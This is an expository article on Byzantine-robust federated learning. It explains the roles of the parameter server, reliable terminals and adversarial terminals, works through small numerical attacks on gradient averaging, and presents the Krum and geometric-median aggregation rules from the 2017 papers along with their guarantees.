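# Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with a Parameter Server: The Roles of the Server, Reliable Terminals and Adversaries

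## The server, the reliable terminals, the adversaries, and the two goals

Byzantine-robust federated learning trains one model across many devices when some of them may send false results. A central machine, the parameter server, holds the model, while the devices, here called terminals (also known as workers, clients or users), hold the data. Each terminal works out how the model should change to fit its own data and sends the result to the server, which combines all the results into a single change and starts the next round. A terminal is Byzantine if it may send anything at all. A robust method still produces a useful model when a limited number of terminals are Byzantine and the server is not told which ones.

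### Loss, gradient and federated learning

A model has d adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector w. A loss function f(w; z) measures how badly the model does on one data sample z. In linear regression, for instance, it is half the squared difference between the predicted and true values. The loss L(w) is the average of f(w; z) over all samples, and training means choosing w to make L(w) low.

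The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of slopes of the loss, one slope for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a step the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma_t \nabla L(w_t)$$

The number γ is the step size, or learning rate. For example, if a model has a single parameter w and the loss ½(w−2)², the gradient is w−2. With a step size of 0.1, a model that starts at w = 0 moves to 0.2, a tenth of the way to the best value, 2. The next step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. With many parameters, the distance to the minimum also shrinks exponentially if the step size is suitable and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola.

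For a long time, companies trained models in data centres, on data they had first collected from its owners. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe the privacy risk of that arrangement and the alternative that Google researchers proposed, federated learning, which Google was then testing in its phone keyboard, Gboard. In federated learning, the data stays on the phones, and only models and gradients are sent between the phones and the server.

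This is possible because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If terminal i has the local loss L_i, a server that averages the n local gradients obtains exactly the gradient of the average loss, so it can run gradient descent on data it never receives. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) recalls that, when every terminal follows instructions, this procedure provably reaches a minimum if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and otherwise a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

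The server cannot verify an upload, because it lacks the data needed to recompute the gradient and the devices belong to other people. The first challenge of federated learning that Chen and colleagues list is that an outside attacker can easily reprogram such a device and control it completely.

### The Byzantine generals

Such behaviour is called Byzantine after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about computer systems in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper illustrates the problem with generals whose divisions are camped around an enemy city. The generals communicate only by messenger and have to agree on a common plan, but some of them are traitors.

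Lamport and colleagues wanted a procedure to ensure that all loyal generals decide on the same plan and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one.

The first condition is hard to meet even with only three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was to retreat. Either the commander gave two different orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. From this case Lamport and colleagues derived the general result that, with ordinary unsigned messages, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. They called the second condition "hard to formalize" and did not try to define a bad plan, but they suggested that the generals combine their reports by a robust method such as a majority vote.

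In federated learning, the second condition is the harder one to meet. Agreement is automatic because the terminals report only to the server, so a traitor cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients, and the server then sends the same model to everyone. The second condition can be stated formally in a natural way, with a bad plan defined as a model with a high loss.

The classical remedy, in which several machines each carry out every step and compare results, does not suit the terminals. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers two ways of applying it. The machines could agree on a set of data and each compute the update from it, but they would all do the same heavy work, which defeats the purpose of distributing it. If they instead agreed only on the update, none of them could check that anyone had computed it from real data.

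### One round

Training proceeds in rounds. In round t the following happens.

1. The server broadcasts the current model w_t to all n terminals.
2. Each reliable terminal computes a local gradient g_i at w_t from its own m data samples. An adversary prepares any vector it likes.
3. All terminals upload their vectors within the round. If one sends nothing, the server fills in a default.
4. The server applies an aggregation rule, a function A that turns the n uploads into one global gradient.
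5. The server updates the model: w_{t+1} = w_t − γ_t A(g_1, …, g_n).

In ordinary federated learning, A is the average. Since 2017, nearly all work on robustness has changed step 4, added something just before it, or changed what the terminals compute in step 2.

A reliable terminal can compute its gradient from all m samples (the batch gradient), which is accurate but slow, or from one sample drawn at random (the stochastic gradient), which is fast but noisy. The usual compromise is a mini-batch, a small random subset of the samples. Averaging over 100 samples instead of one makes the standard deviation of the noise ten times smaller, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

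Blanchard and colleagues assume that these estimates are unbiased, so that their mean over many draws is the true gradient, and that the reliable terminals draw their samples independently from the same distribution. The second assumption makes the reliable uploads cluster around the true gradient, so the server can judge an unusual upload by comparing it with the cluster. If the reliable terminals hold different kinds of data, their uploads spread out even without noise, and an honest terminal with unusual data starts to look like an adversary.

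In Chen and colleagues' slightly different model, each terminal keeps a fixed set of samples and reuses all of them in every round. Even a perfectly secure system then has some statistical error, because a finite number of samples can't determine the underlying distribution exactly.

The default in step 3 has a precedent in the story of the generals, where a lieutenant who receives no order retreats. Blanchard and colleagues replace a missing upload with the zero vector, and Chen and colleagues allow an arbitrary value. Both can do so because rounds are synchronous. Reliable uploads always arrive in time, so a missing upload means that the terminal is faulty. This inference would be unsafe with real phones, which can lose their connection without being faulty.

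### What each party knows

This setting assumes an honest server, which broadcasts the true current model and applies the aggregation rule as written. Blanchard and colleagues state the assumption in a footnote and add that replication could remove the server as a single point of failure. Early work commonly made the same assumption. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), one of the papers that drop it, remarks that research so far had mostly ignored the possibility of a Byzantine server.

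The server is also given f, an upper bound on the number of adversaries among the n terminals, but not their identities. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating this bound from past failure statistics. That is reasonable for hardware faults but less so for attacks, because an attacker can take over more devices than before.

According to *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), no algorithm can give a general guarantee once f reaches n/2. The reason is symmetry. Suppose five of ten terminals upload w−2 and the other five upload w−12. The model should be at 2 if the first five are reliable, and at 12 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so wherever it puts the model, it is off by at least 5 in one of them.

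The attacker who controls the adversaries has every advantage short of breaking into the server. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the adversaries know the data on all the terminals, the programs that the terminals and the server run, and the random numbers that the server draws. They also know what the other terminals upload before choosing their own uploads. They collude, so one adversary can send a vector just to make another's look normal. The attacker may also control a different set of terminals in each round, so a terminal's past good behaviour is little evidence that it is still reliable.

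Chen and colleagues point out that averaging only a random subset of the uploads does not defend against the adversaries. Because the adversaries know the random numbers, they know which uploads the server will select and can shape their own accordingly.

No real attacker with a few hundred hijacked phones can see all this. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), an early survey of the field, gives the reason for assuming it anyway. A Byzantine adversary could deliberately do anything a malfunctioning terminal does, so a method that withstands every possible upload also withstands crashes, faulty memory, and honest computation on corrupted data. The argument is sound, but a method that fails against an all-knowing adversary may still do well against real attackers, and a defence built for the worst case may give up accuracy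 that it could have kept. The assumption persists in *Bant* (2025), which gives Byzantine workers access to the computations of all the others.

### Convergence and optimality

Dong and colleagues state that secure learning algorithms have two objectives, convergence and optimality. In their setup, the parameter server updates and broadcasts the model, the reliable terminals upload local gradients, and the Byzantine adversaries take arbitrarily bad actions and may collude to make the model's predictions worse.

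The third entry is odd in a list of functions needed to reach two goals, because the adversaries contribute to neither. It is best read as describing what the server and reliable terminals must withstand. The server's entry omits aggregation, which most defences depend on and which appears only in the description of a round that follows. Dong and colleagues also define the two goals fairly informally. The optimal model is the one that minimises a sum of losses, and the server keeps updating until that sum converges.

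More exact definitions need a loss to refer to. Let R be the set of reliable terminals and |R| their number. The reliable loss is

$$L_R(w) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} L_i(w)$$

Convergence has two meanings in this literature. The first is that the models w_t approach some limit w_∞, so that ‖w_t − w_∞‖ goes to zero, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. This doesn't specify what the limit is. The second is that ‖∇L_R(w_t)‖, the length of the gradient of the loss to be minimised, goes to zero or eventually stays below a stated bound. This meaning includes part of the other goal, because a point with zero gradient is a minimum if L_R is convex.

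Optimality means that the final model ŵ minimises the reliable loss, exactly or within a stated gap ε:

$$L_R(\hat{w}) - \min_w L_R(w) \le \varepsilon$$

There are other ways to measure the gap, and the right one depends on the shape of the loss. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, use three. For strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point, they bound the distance from ŵ to that point. A loss that is merely convex may have a flat bottom with many equally good models, and there they bound the excess loss, as in the formula above. For non-convex losses they bound the length of the gradient. (All three refer to the expected loss on fresh data, which in their setting is the same for every terminal.)

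That last measure is a weaker goal, used because the losses of neural networks have many valleys. Finding the deepest one is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives this as its reason for seeking a point with zero gradient instead. Blanchard and colleagues say that even with all the data in one place and no adversaries, trying to prove that the model tends to a local minimum is generally hopeless, so they aim for a "flat" region, where the gradient is small.

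A small gradient guarantees little about how good a model is. The loss (w²−1)² has zero gradient at −1, 0 and 1. It reaches its minimum of zero at −1 and 1, but has a local maximum at 0. Convergence to any of the three would satisfy a theorem that guarantees only a stationary point. Gradient descent seldom stops at a local maximum in ordinary training, but an adversary who can alter the steps might keep the model at points where it would not otherwise stay.

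A bound on quality also need not require the models to settle. Under the non-convex guarantee of Yin and colleagues, at least one of the models visited during training has a small gradient, but the last one may not, and the models may keep moving.

### Whose loss

The reliable loss excludes the adversaries. Dong and colleagues instead want to minimise a sum over all K terminals, including the adversaries, and to do so "without impairment" from them.

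The difference does not matter when, as Chen and colleagues assume, every terminal draws its data from one distribution and the adversaries lie about their data without altering it. The expected loss is then the same for all terminals, so leaving some out does not move its minimum. Dong and colleagues allow the distributions to differ, so the choice matters. If eight reliable terminals each have the loss ½(w−2)² and two adversaries hold genuine data with the loss ½(w−7)² each, the sum over all ten is lowest at w = 3, while the sum over the reliable eight is lowest at w = 2.

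No server can aim at 3, because it learns about the adversaries' data only from their uploads, and the adversaries can consistently behave like terminals whose data favours 107. *RSA* (2018), a paper on learning from differing datasets, concludes that minimising the summed loss over all workers is meaningless when some are Byzantine, because those workers can always keep their data from the learner. It minimises the regular workers' loss instead. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) gives the same argument and calls the older goal "vacuous" when some workers are Byzantine.

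The reliable loss was already a target before 2018. Su (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, aimed to minimise the average cost of the non-faulty agents in a simpler problem, with convex costs and a single number to choose. Su explained that even this is generally impossible because the faulty agents behave arbitrarily and nobody knows which they are. Su therefore minimised a weighted average of the non-faulty agents' costs, in which the weights may be unequal. One of the paper's algorithms ensures that at least ⌈n/2⌉ − φ non-faulty agents have weights bounded away from zero, where n is the total number of agents and φ is the actual number of faulty ones. With ten agents, two of them faulty, this bound covers only three of the eight non-faulty agents, and the other five could have almost no weight.

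Minimizing the reliable loss is therefore the right goal, but a server cannot always achieve it. *Robust Distributed Learning* adds that even an approximate solution is impossible in general unless the differences between the honest workers' data are limited.

### Ten terminals and a plain average

A small example shows how the two goals differ. A model has one parameter, w, and there are ten terminals, of which eight are reliable and two are adversaries. Each reliable terminal has the loss ½(w−2)², so it uploads the gradient w−2, and the best model is w = 2. The server averages the ten uploads.

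First let both adversaries upload −40 in every round, whatever the model is. The averaged gradient is

$$\frac{8(w-2) - 80}{10} = 0.8(w-2) - 8$$

which is zero at w = 12. Training converges to that point for any constant step size below 2.5. As the model approaches 12, the global gradient fades to nothing and the steps die away, just as they would in a healthy run. Yet each reliable terminal is still uploading a gradient of 10, and the reliable loss is 50 where it could be 0. The adversaries could have picked another destination equally well: if both upload a constant c, the model settles at 2 − c/4.

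Now let both upload −100(w−2), the true gradient reversed and magnified a hundredfold. (Dong and colleagues use the same reversal, with two adversaries among ten terminals, in an experiment of their own.) The average becomes

$$\frac{8(w-2) - 200(w-2)}{10} = -19.2(w-2)$$

The sign is wrong, so each step moves away from 2 and multiplies the distance by 1 + 19.2γ. Training therefore diverges for any constant positive step size.

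The table shows how the model changes from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. It also includes a run in which the two adversaries follow the protocol, one in which they send nothing and the server fills in zeros, and one in which the server never updates the model.

| Case | w after 1 round | after 10 | after 50 | Reliable loss in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten upload w−2 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.99 | 0 |
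| Two silent, default 0 | 0.16 | 1.13 | 1.97 | 0 |
| Two upload −40 | 0.96 | 6.79 | 11.81 | 50 |
| Two upload −100(w−2) | −3.84 | about −90,000 | about −4 × 10²³ | unbounded |
| Server never moves the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Silence is a weak attack here because the zeros only shorten the steps. The constant upload does more lasting harm than its modest effect in the first round suggests. It is also harder to notice than the reversal. Anyone who watches the model will see the reversal within a few rounds, but a run that settles at 12 looks like a success unless someone tests the model on trustworthy data.

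The last row is the extreme case of convergence without learning. Its models settle at once, and no adversary can disturb them. Yin and colleagues make the same point about a master machine that always outputs zero, which is unaffected by Byzantine failures but statistically useless. In this example, the motionless server ends with a lower reliable loss than the averaging server under the constant attack (2 versus 50), but only because it started near the right answer. It does not converge under the second meaning of convergence, because the reliable gradient stays at −2. Neither does the run that settles at 12, where the reliable gradient is 10.

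Plain averaging thus fails to achieve optimality with one pair of uploads and fails to achieve either goal with another. Giving the terminals unequal fixed weights would not solve the problem, as Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 for every weighted sum that gives each upload a nonzero weight.

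## 2017: the server stops averaging

In 2017 two groups of researchers replaced averaging with aggregation rules that a few bad uploads cannot control. Reliable terminals still computed and uploaded gradients, but the server now had to determine how much each upload should count. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule that uses a single upload and discards the rest, and they proved a theorem about convergence. Chen and colleagues proposed a kind of median and bounded the distance between the trained model and the best one.

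### One adversary controls any weighted average

Suppose the server computes a fixed weighted sum of the uploads, A = Σ λ_i g_i, in which no weight λ_i is zero. Blanchard and colleagues prove in two lines that a single adversary can make the server output any vector u it likes. If the adversary is terminal n, it uploads

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i g_i\right)$$

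The server multiplies the adversary's upload by λ_n and adds the other weighted uploads, which cancel, leaving u, the output the adversary wants. For example, if nine of ten terminals are reliable and each uploads −2, and every weight is 1/10, an adversary that wants an output of 5 uploads 68, because (68 − 18)/10 = 5.

The adversary can repeat this in every round, so it controls how the model changes. Giving its upload a smaller weight does not help, because the adversary can upload a larger vector. A weight of zero would exclude the adversary, but the server lacks the information to assign that weight to the right terminal.

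An attacker must know the other uploads to use the exact formula. A real attacker may not know them, but can upload u/λ_n instead. The output then differs from u only by the weighted sum of the other gradients, which hardly matters if u is large.

### Two adversaries defeat the most central upload

Instead of averaging the uploads, the server could choose the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one adversary but not two.

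A little algebra explains why. If ḡ is the mean of all n uploads, then

$$\sum_{j}\|g_i-g_j\|^2 = n\,\|g_i-\bar g\|^2 + \sum_{j}\|g_j-\bar g\|^2$$

The last sum is the same for every i, so the rule always picks the upload nearest the mean. Two adversaries can exploit this if one uploads a distant vector that pulls the mean away from the reliable uploads and the other uploads a vector equal to the resulting mean.

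Suppose five reliable terminals upload 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and two adversaries want the server to use 10. The first adversary uploads 54.95 and the second uploads 10. The seven numbers add up to 70, so their mean is 10, and the server picks the second adversary's upload because it equals the mean. For any other target u, the first adversary uploads 6u − 5.05 and the second uploads u.

When a lone adversary moves its upload away from the others, the mean of all n uploads moves only 1/n as far, and some reliable upload remains closer to the mean. With six reliable terminals and one adversary, the server can select the adversary's upload only if its distance from the mean of the reliable uploads is at most 1.4 times that of the nearest reliable upload.

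The server could also look for a majority that agrees by examining every subset of n − f uploads and keeping the one whose two most distant members are closest together. Blanchard and colleagues consider this more robust but far too slow. With n = 100 terminals, f = 20 of them adversaries, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ subsets.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues combined the two ideas in a rule they named Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. Each upload receives a score, the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours only:

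$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

Here N(i) contains the n − f − 2 uploads closest to g_i. The server uses the upload with the lowest score as the global gradient. It breaks ties by choosing the upload from the terminal with the smallest identifier. A remote upload no longer affects the scores of the reliable ones, so the helper in the two-adversary attack has no effect.

The proof relies on each upload having n − f − 2 neighbours, which leaves f + 1 of the other n − 1 uploads as non-neighbours. At most f terminals are adversaries, so at least one of these non-neighbours is reliable. Any adversary's upload among a reliable upload's neighbours is at least as close to it as that reliable non-neighbour, so distances between reliable uploads limit the score of every reliable upload.

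The server can still select an adversary's upload, but only if its score is no higher than those of the reliable uploads. At least n − 2f − 2 of the selected upload's neighbours are reliable, and its low score means that it lies near them. This step requires n − 2f − 2 to be at least one, which gives the condition n > 2f + 2.

Under this condition, Krum tolerates 2 adversaries among 7 terminals, 3 among 10 and 48 among 100. The general limit of fewer than n/2 would allow one more in each case. *Brief Announcement*, a short summary by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues from July 2017, therefore describes the tolerance as "(asymptotically) up to half" of the workers. The preprint leaves open whether Krum's condition could be relaxed.

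The server computes about n² distances between vectors of d numbers and sorts n lists of n distances, so Krum takes O(n²(d + log n)) time. Averaging takes only O(nd), so Krum is slower by roughly a factor of n, which is acceptable for a few hundred terminals but burdensome for a million. Blanchard and colleagues cared more that the time grows only linearly with d, since they had models with up to 160 billion parameters in mind. They compare Krum with an earlier method for approximate agreement among machines, which takes time of order n^d. With ten terminals and a model of only 100 parameters, n^d is already 10¹⁰⁰.

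### Krum on seven uploads

In this example, the five reliable uploads stay the same, but both adversaries upload 10. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score is the sum of the squared distances to three neighbours.

| Upload | Three nearest uploads | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.0625 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.3125 |
| 0.95 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.0625 | 0.0875 |
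| 1.0 | 0.95, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.1025 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.95, 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.04 | 0.0725 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.1225 | 0.2525 |
| 10 (each) | 10, 1.3, 1.1 | 0 + 75.69 + 79.21 | 154.90 |

Krum picks 1.1, which is 0.09 from the reliable mean of 1.01. The mean of all seven uploads is 3.58. The two adversaries' uploads are at distance zero from each other, but each one's score also depends on its distance to two reliable uploads, which are far away.

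A subtler attack does better. If both adversaries copy the lowest reliable upload, 0.7, three uploads now have that value, each with a score of 0.0625. The score of 1.1 is still 0.0725, so Krum picks 0.7, which is 0.31 below the reliable mean. The plain average of all seven uploads is 0.92, only 0.09 below the reliable mean. Krum rules out large errors, but it can make a small error larger than averaging would.

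### A definition of resilience

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a property that would guarantee learning with any aggregation rule that has it, so they defined one separately from Krum. Let the reliable uploads be independent random vectors, each distributed like G, a gradient estimate whose mean is the true gradient ∇L. Up to f other uploads may be anything, and may depend on the reliable ones. The rule A is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, if it meets two conditions. The first concerns the expected output E[A]:

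$$\langle \mathbb{E}[A], \nabla L\rangle \ge (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|\nabla L\|^2 > 0$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90° apart. On average, then, the server's step goes downhill, though in a single round the output may still point the wrong way. If α = 30°, the expected output's component along the gradient must be at least half the gradient's length.

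The second condition keeps the output from fluctuating wildly. For r = 2, 3 and 4, a linear combination of products

$$\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_1}\cdots\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_{n-1}}, \qquad r_1+\dots+r_{n-1}=r$$

has to bound E‖A‖^r from above. Without it, an adversary could satisfy the first condition on average and still throw the model far away once in a while.

Krum meets both conditions if n > 2f + 2 and the reliable uploads are accurate enough. Let dσ² be the expected squared distance between a reliable upload and the true gradient, so that √d·σ is the typical length of the noise. The requirement is

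$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|\nabla L\|, \qquad \eta(n,f)^2=2(n-f)+\frac{2f\,\big((f+1)(n-f-1)-1\big)}{n-2f-2}$$

and the angle then follows from sin α = η(n, f)√d·σ/‖∇L‖.

The factor η is 6 for ten terminals with two adversaries and about 36 for a hundred terminals with twenty, so in the larger system the gradient has to be about 36 times as long as the noise. If the noise in a one-sample gradient is as long as the gradient itself, each terminal in that system needs a mini-batch of more than 1,300 samples, which is η². At a fixed share of adversaries, η grows in proportion to n, so a larger system needs more accurate uploads from each terminal, even though it holds more data in total.

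The requirement is sufficient but not necessary. In the seven-upload example, η is about 7.3 and the standard deviation of the reliable uploads is about 0.2, so the theorem requires a gradient above roughly 1.5. The reliable mean is only 1.01, so the theorem does not guarantee a good choice, but Krum still makes one against the two uploads of 10.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient ∇L(w_t) tends to zero with probability one. The loss may be non-convex, but far from the origin its gradient must point roughly outward and have a norm clearly above zero, so that the parameters cannot diverge. The loss must also be smooth and non-negative, and the moments of the gradient estimates must satisfy certain bounds. The step sizes γ_t must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with γ_t = 1/t.

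The proof first shows that the model stays within a bounded region, then tracks the loss. In expectation, each round lowers the loss by an amount proportional to γ_t‖∇L(w_t)‖², apart from a disturbance proportional to γ_t². The disturbances have a finite sum because the γ_t² do. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the total decrease is also finite. If the gradient's length stayed above some positive value, the decreases would sum to infinity because the γ_t do. The gradient must therefore shrink to zero. This argument applies to any (α, f)-resilient rule, not only Krum.

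The theorem imposes its noise requirement at every possible model, so where the gradient is zero, the noise must be zero too. Ordinary training usually fails this requirement because samples have different gradients even at the best model, so a mini-batch gradient still fluctuates there.

Blanchard and colleagues recognise this and offer a weaker reading, in which the model reaches a basin where ‖∇L‖ ≤ η(n, f)√d·σ and the loss is "almost flat". Inside the basin, the adversaries can use the noise to bias the server's choice. For the loss ½(w − 2)² with seven terminals, two adversaries and noise of 0.2, the basin runs from about w = 0.5 to w = 3.5, and the loss at its edge is about 1.1. Mini-batches 100 times as large would make the basin ten times narrower and the loss at its edge 100 times smaller.

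The theorem therefore concerns convergence in the second sense, where the gradient vanishes, and its realistic version only bounds the gradient. For a strongly convex loss, this also bounds the distance to the best model, but in general it does not. The theorem does not bound the reliable loss or state how many rounds are needed. Blanchard and colleagues ask at the end whether η could be made smaller. The factor √d also matters for models with many parameters, and later attacks exploited it.

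### Krum in experiments

*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the version for the NIPS conference that December, calls Krum the first provably Byzantine-resilient rule for distributed stochastic gradient descent and adds experiments. According to the published peer reviews, the tests in the submitted draft used two small datasets: spambase, with 4,601 e-mails to classify as spam or not, and MNIST, with 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The MNIST model was a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network. Each reliable terminal computed its gradient from only three samples per round.

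Krum was ahead of averaging when a third of the terminals were Byzantine, but lagged far behind it when there were no adversaries. It lagged because it bases each step on one terminal's upload and uses the other uploads only to choose that one. When n terminals each use three samples, an averaging server bases its step on 3n samples, while Krum bases its step on three.

Another experiment measured how much this resilience increased the error at round 500. One reviewer pointed out that 500 rounds with mini-batches of 100 cover 50,000 samples, less than one pass through MNIST. That figure is for one terminal, but Krum's steps are also based on only that many samples. The comparison therefore describes an early phase of training and gives little evidence of which rule would end with the better model.

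Another reviewer voted against the paper, arguing that averaging would remain very competitive at realistic failure rates and that nobody would accept Krum's loss of accuracy without being certain that at least a third of the machines were Byzantine. This argument is reasonable for crashes and mild errors, but it fails against a deliberate attacker, because one adversary can control the average however many terminals there are. The reviewer's objection that Krum loses accuracy when there is no attack is still valid.

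Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several uploads, reduces that loss. In the version that Blanchard and colleagues analyse in the preprint, the server picks an upload with Krum, removes it and repeats until it has picked s uploads. Their proof requires n − s > 2f + 2, but the preprint's experiment set s to n − f. The proof cannot cover that choice because n − s would then equal f, which is always less than 2f + 2.

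A simpler version computes the scores once and averages the s uploads with the lowest scores. On the seven uploads, with both adversaries at 10 and s = 5, it averages the five reliable ones and returns 1.01. The preprint left open whether this one-pass version is resilient. *Supplementary proofs*, a later technical report on AggregaThor, proves a weak form of resilience for Multi-Krum. It also gives the speed of Multi-Krum without adversaries as √(s/n) times that of averaging, or about 85 per cent when five of seven uploads are averaged.

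*Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020), a patent application, also claims a mixed rule. In each round the server averages with probability p and applies Krum otherwise, and p falls as training goes on. This would recover some speed, but it leaves the averaged rounds unprotected, and an adversary needs only one such round to set the model's parameters to any values it chooses.

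### The geometric median of batch means

Chen and colleagues chose a different centre, the geometric median. The geometric median of a set of points g_i is the point y that minimises the sum of distances to them, Σ‖y − g_i‖. It need not be one of the points, and for single numbers it is the ordinary median. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the average.

Minimising the sum of distances, rather than squared distances, limits how hard an adversary can pull on the centre. With squared distances, a point's pull is proportional to its distance from the centre, so an adversary can pull harder by moving farther away. Without the square, every point pulls with the same force, and only its direction matters.

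In the seven-upload example, the geometric median is 1.1, the same as Krum's choice. It would still be 1.1 if the adversaries uploaded ten million instead of 10. They can't move the median outside the range from 0.95 to 1.1, whereas they moved Krum's choice to 0.7 by copying the upload 0.7.

In higher dimensions the protection is weaker, but it remains. Chen and colleagues adapt an earlier lemma about points that mostly lie close together. If a share 1 − β of them lies within a distance r of some location, with β below one half, then the geometric median lies within

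$$\frac{2(1-\beta)}{1-2\beta}\,r$$

of that location. When a quarter of the points are bad, this is 3r. When 45 per cent are bad, it is 11r.

Noise in each upload makes a median of single uploads less accurate, so the server first averages uploads within groups. Each round has three steps.

1. It divides the n uploads into k batches of equal size, which it fixed before training began, and computes the mean of each batch.
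2. It computes the geometric median of the k batch means.
3. It takes an ordinary gradient descent step with that median as the global gradient.

With k = 1 this is plain averaging, and with k = n it is the geometric median of the uploads themselves. One adversary can spoil the mean of its batch, and in the worst case every adversary is in a different batch, so the server needs more than twice as many batches as adversaries. Chen and colleagues require 2(1+ε)f ≤ k ≤ n, where ε is a fixed positive number that may be small. The rule therefore tolerates f adversaries if 2(1+ε)f ≤ n. With 100 terminals, ten adversaries and ε = 0.25, the server can use 25 batches of four, and the adversaries can spoil at most ten of them.

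No simple formula gives the exact geometric median, so the server approximates it. The approximation error can grow with the length of the longest batch mean, which an adversary can make arbitrarily long. Chen and colleagues therefore have the server first discard batch means above a certain length. The server then does O(nd + fd log³N) work per round, where N = nm is the total number of samples. For many terminals, this is much less than Krum requires.

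### Why the rounds depend on one another

Krum's analysis assumes fresh samples in every round, so the new gradients depend on earlier ones only through the current model. Chen and colleagues give up this advantage by reusing each terminal's samples to save communication. Full-batch gradient descent needs few rounds, and they cite a demonstration that stochastic gradient descent requires 10 to 100 times as much communication.

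Reusing the data makes the proof harder. If a model w is fixed before anyone looks at the data, standard inequalities show that the average gradient over many samples is probably close to the true gradient at w. This no longer applies after the first round, because the model then depends on the samples. The adversaries also know all the data, and can use their uploads to steer the model towards a point where the average gradient over the samples is far from the true gradient. Since their behaviour is arbitrary, nobody can write down how the model in round t depends on the data.

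An opinion poll has the same problem. A sample of 1,000 voters is reliable for a question chosen in advance, but much less reliable for one that an opponent picks from a million possible questions after reading all the answers.

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by proving accuracy at all models simultaneously. With high probability, enough of the batches have, before any tampering, a mean gradient that satisfies a common error bound at every w in the allowed set. So many batches satisfy it that a clear majority is left after the adversaries have spoiled theirs. By the lemma on medians, the aggregated gradient then satisfies

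$$\|A(w) - \nabla L(w)\| \le \xi_1 + \xi_2\,\|w-w^*\| \quad \text{for all } w$$

where L is the expected loss on fresh data, w* is the model that minimises it, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are small if each batch contains many samples. Wherever the adversaries steer the model, the bound is already in force there. They may even change places from round to round, because the bound does not depend on which batches they spoil.

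Chen and colleagues prove a statement about infinitely many models by laying a fine but finite grid over the allowed set. They bound the error at every grid point and add up the probabilities of failure. The error cannot change much between grid points because the gradients vary smoothly. This argument increases the number of samples each batch must have by a logarithmic factor.

### How close the model comes to the best one

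With a uniformly accurate gradient, Chen and colleagues can follow the distance to w* from round to round. They assume that L is strongly convex and that its gradient changes at a limited rate. Let μ be the lower limit on the curvature of L and M the upper limit. With a step size of μ/(2M²), the distance satisfies, with high probability in every round,

$$\|w_t-w^*\| \le \rho^{\,t}\,\|w_0-w^*\| + C\sqrt{\frac{dk}{N}}, \qquad \rho=\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4M^2}}$$

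The effect of the starting point shrinks exponentially with each round, but a fixed error remains. In Chen and colleagues' linear regression example, μ = M = 1 and ρ is about 0.933, so it takes about 33 rounds to cut the effect of the starting point to a tenth. Cutting the remaining error by the same factor takes 100 times as much data. The number of rounds worth running therefore grows only logarithmically with N, which is why the theorem has O(log N) rounds.

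More batches protect against more adversaries, but each batch mean then rests on fewer samples. The best choice is to make k just larger than 2f, or 1 if there are no adversaries. This gives an error of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{df}{N}},\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}\right\}$$

Without adversaries and with all the data in one place, the best possible error is of order √(d/N). Take 100 terminals with 1,000 samples each and a model with 100 parameters. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.03 without adversaries and 0.1 with ten. The constants matter when f is close to n/2. With Chen and colleagues' parameters, the factor in the lemma on medians is 3 + 2/ε, which is 11 for ε = 0.25 and 203 for ε = 0.01.

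This guarantee bounds the model's distance from the optimum w*, which Krum's theorem does not. Adversaries who change their uploads in every round may still keep the model from settling, but it stays within a small ball around w*. The guarantee requires strong convexity, which excludes neural networks, and data drawn from the same distribution at all terminals.

Chen and colleagues suspected that a better algorithm or a finer analysis could remove the extra factor √f. Yin and colleagues took up that question in 2018, using the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

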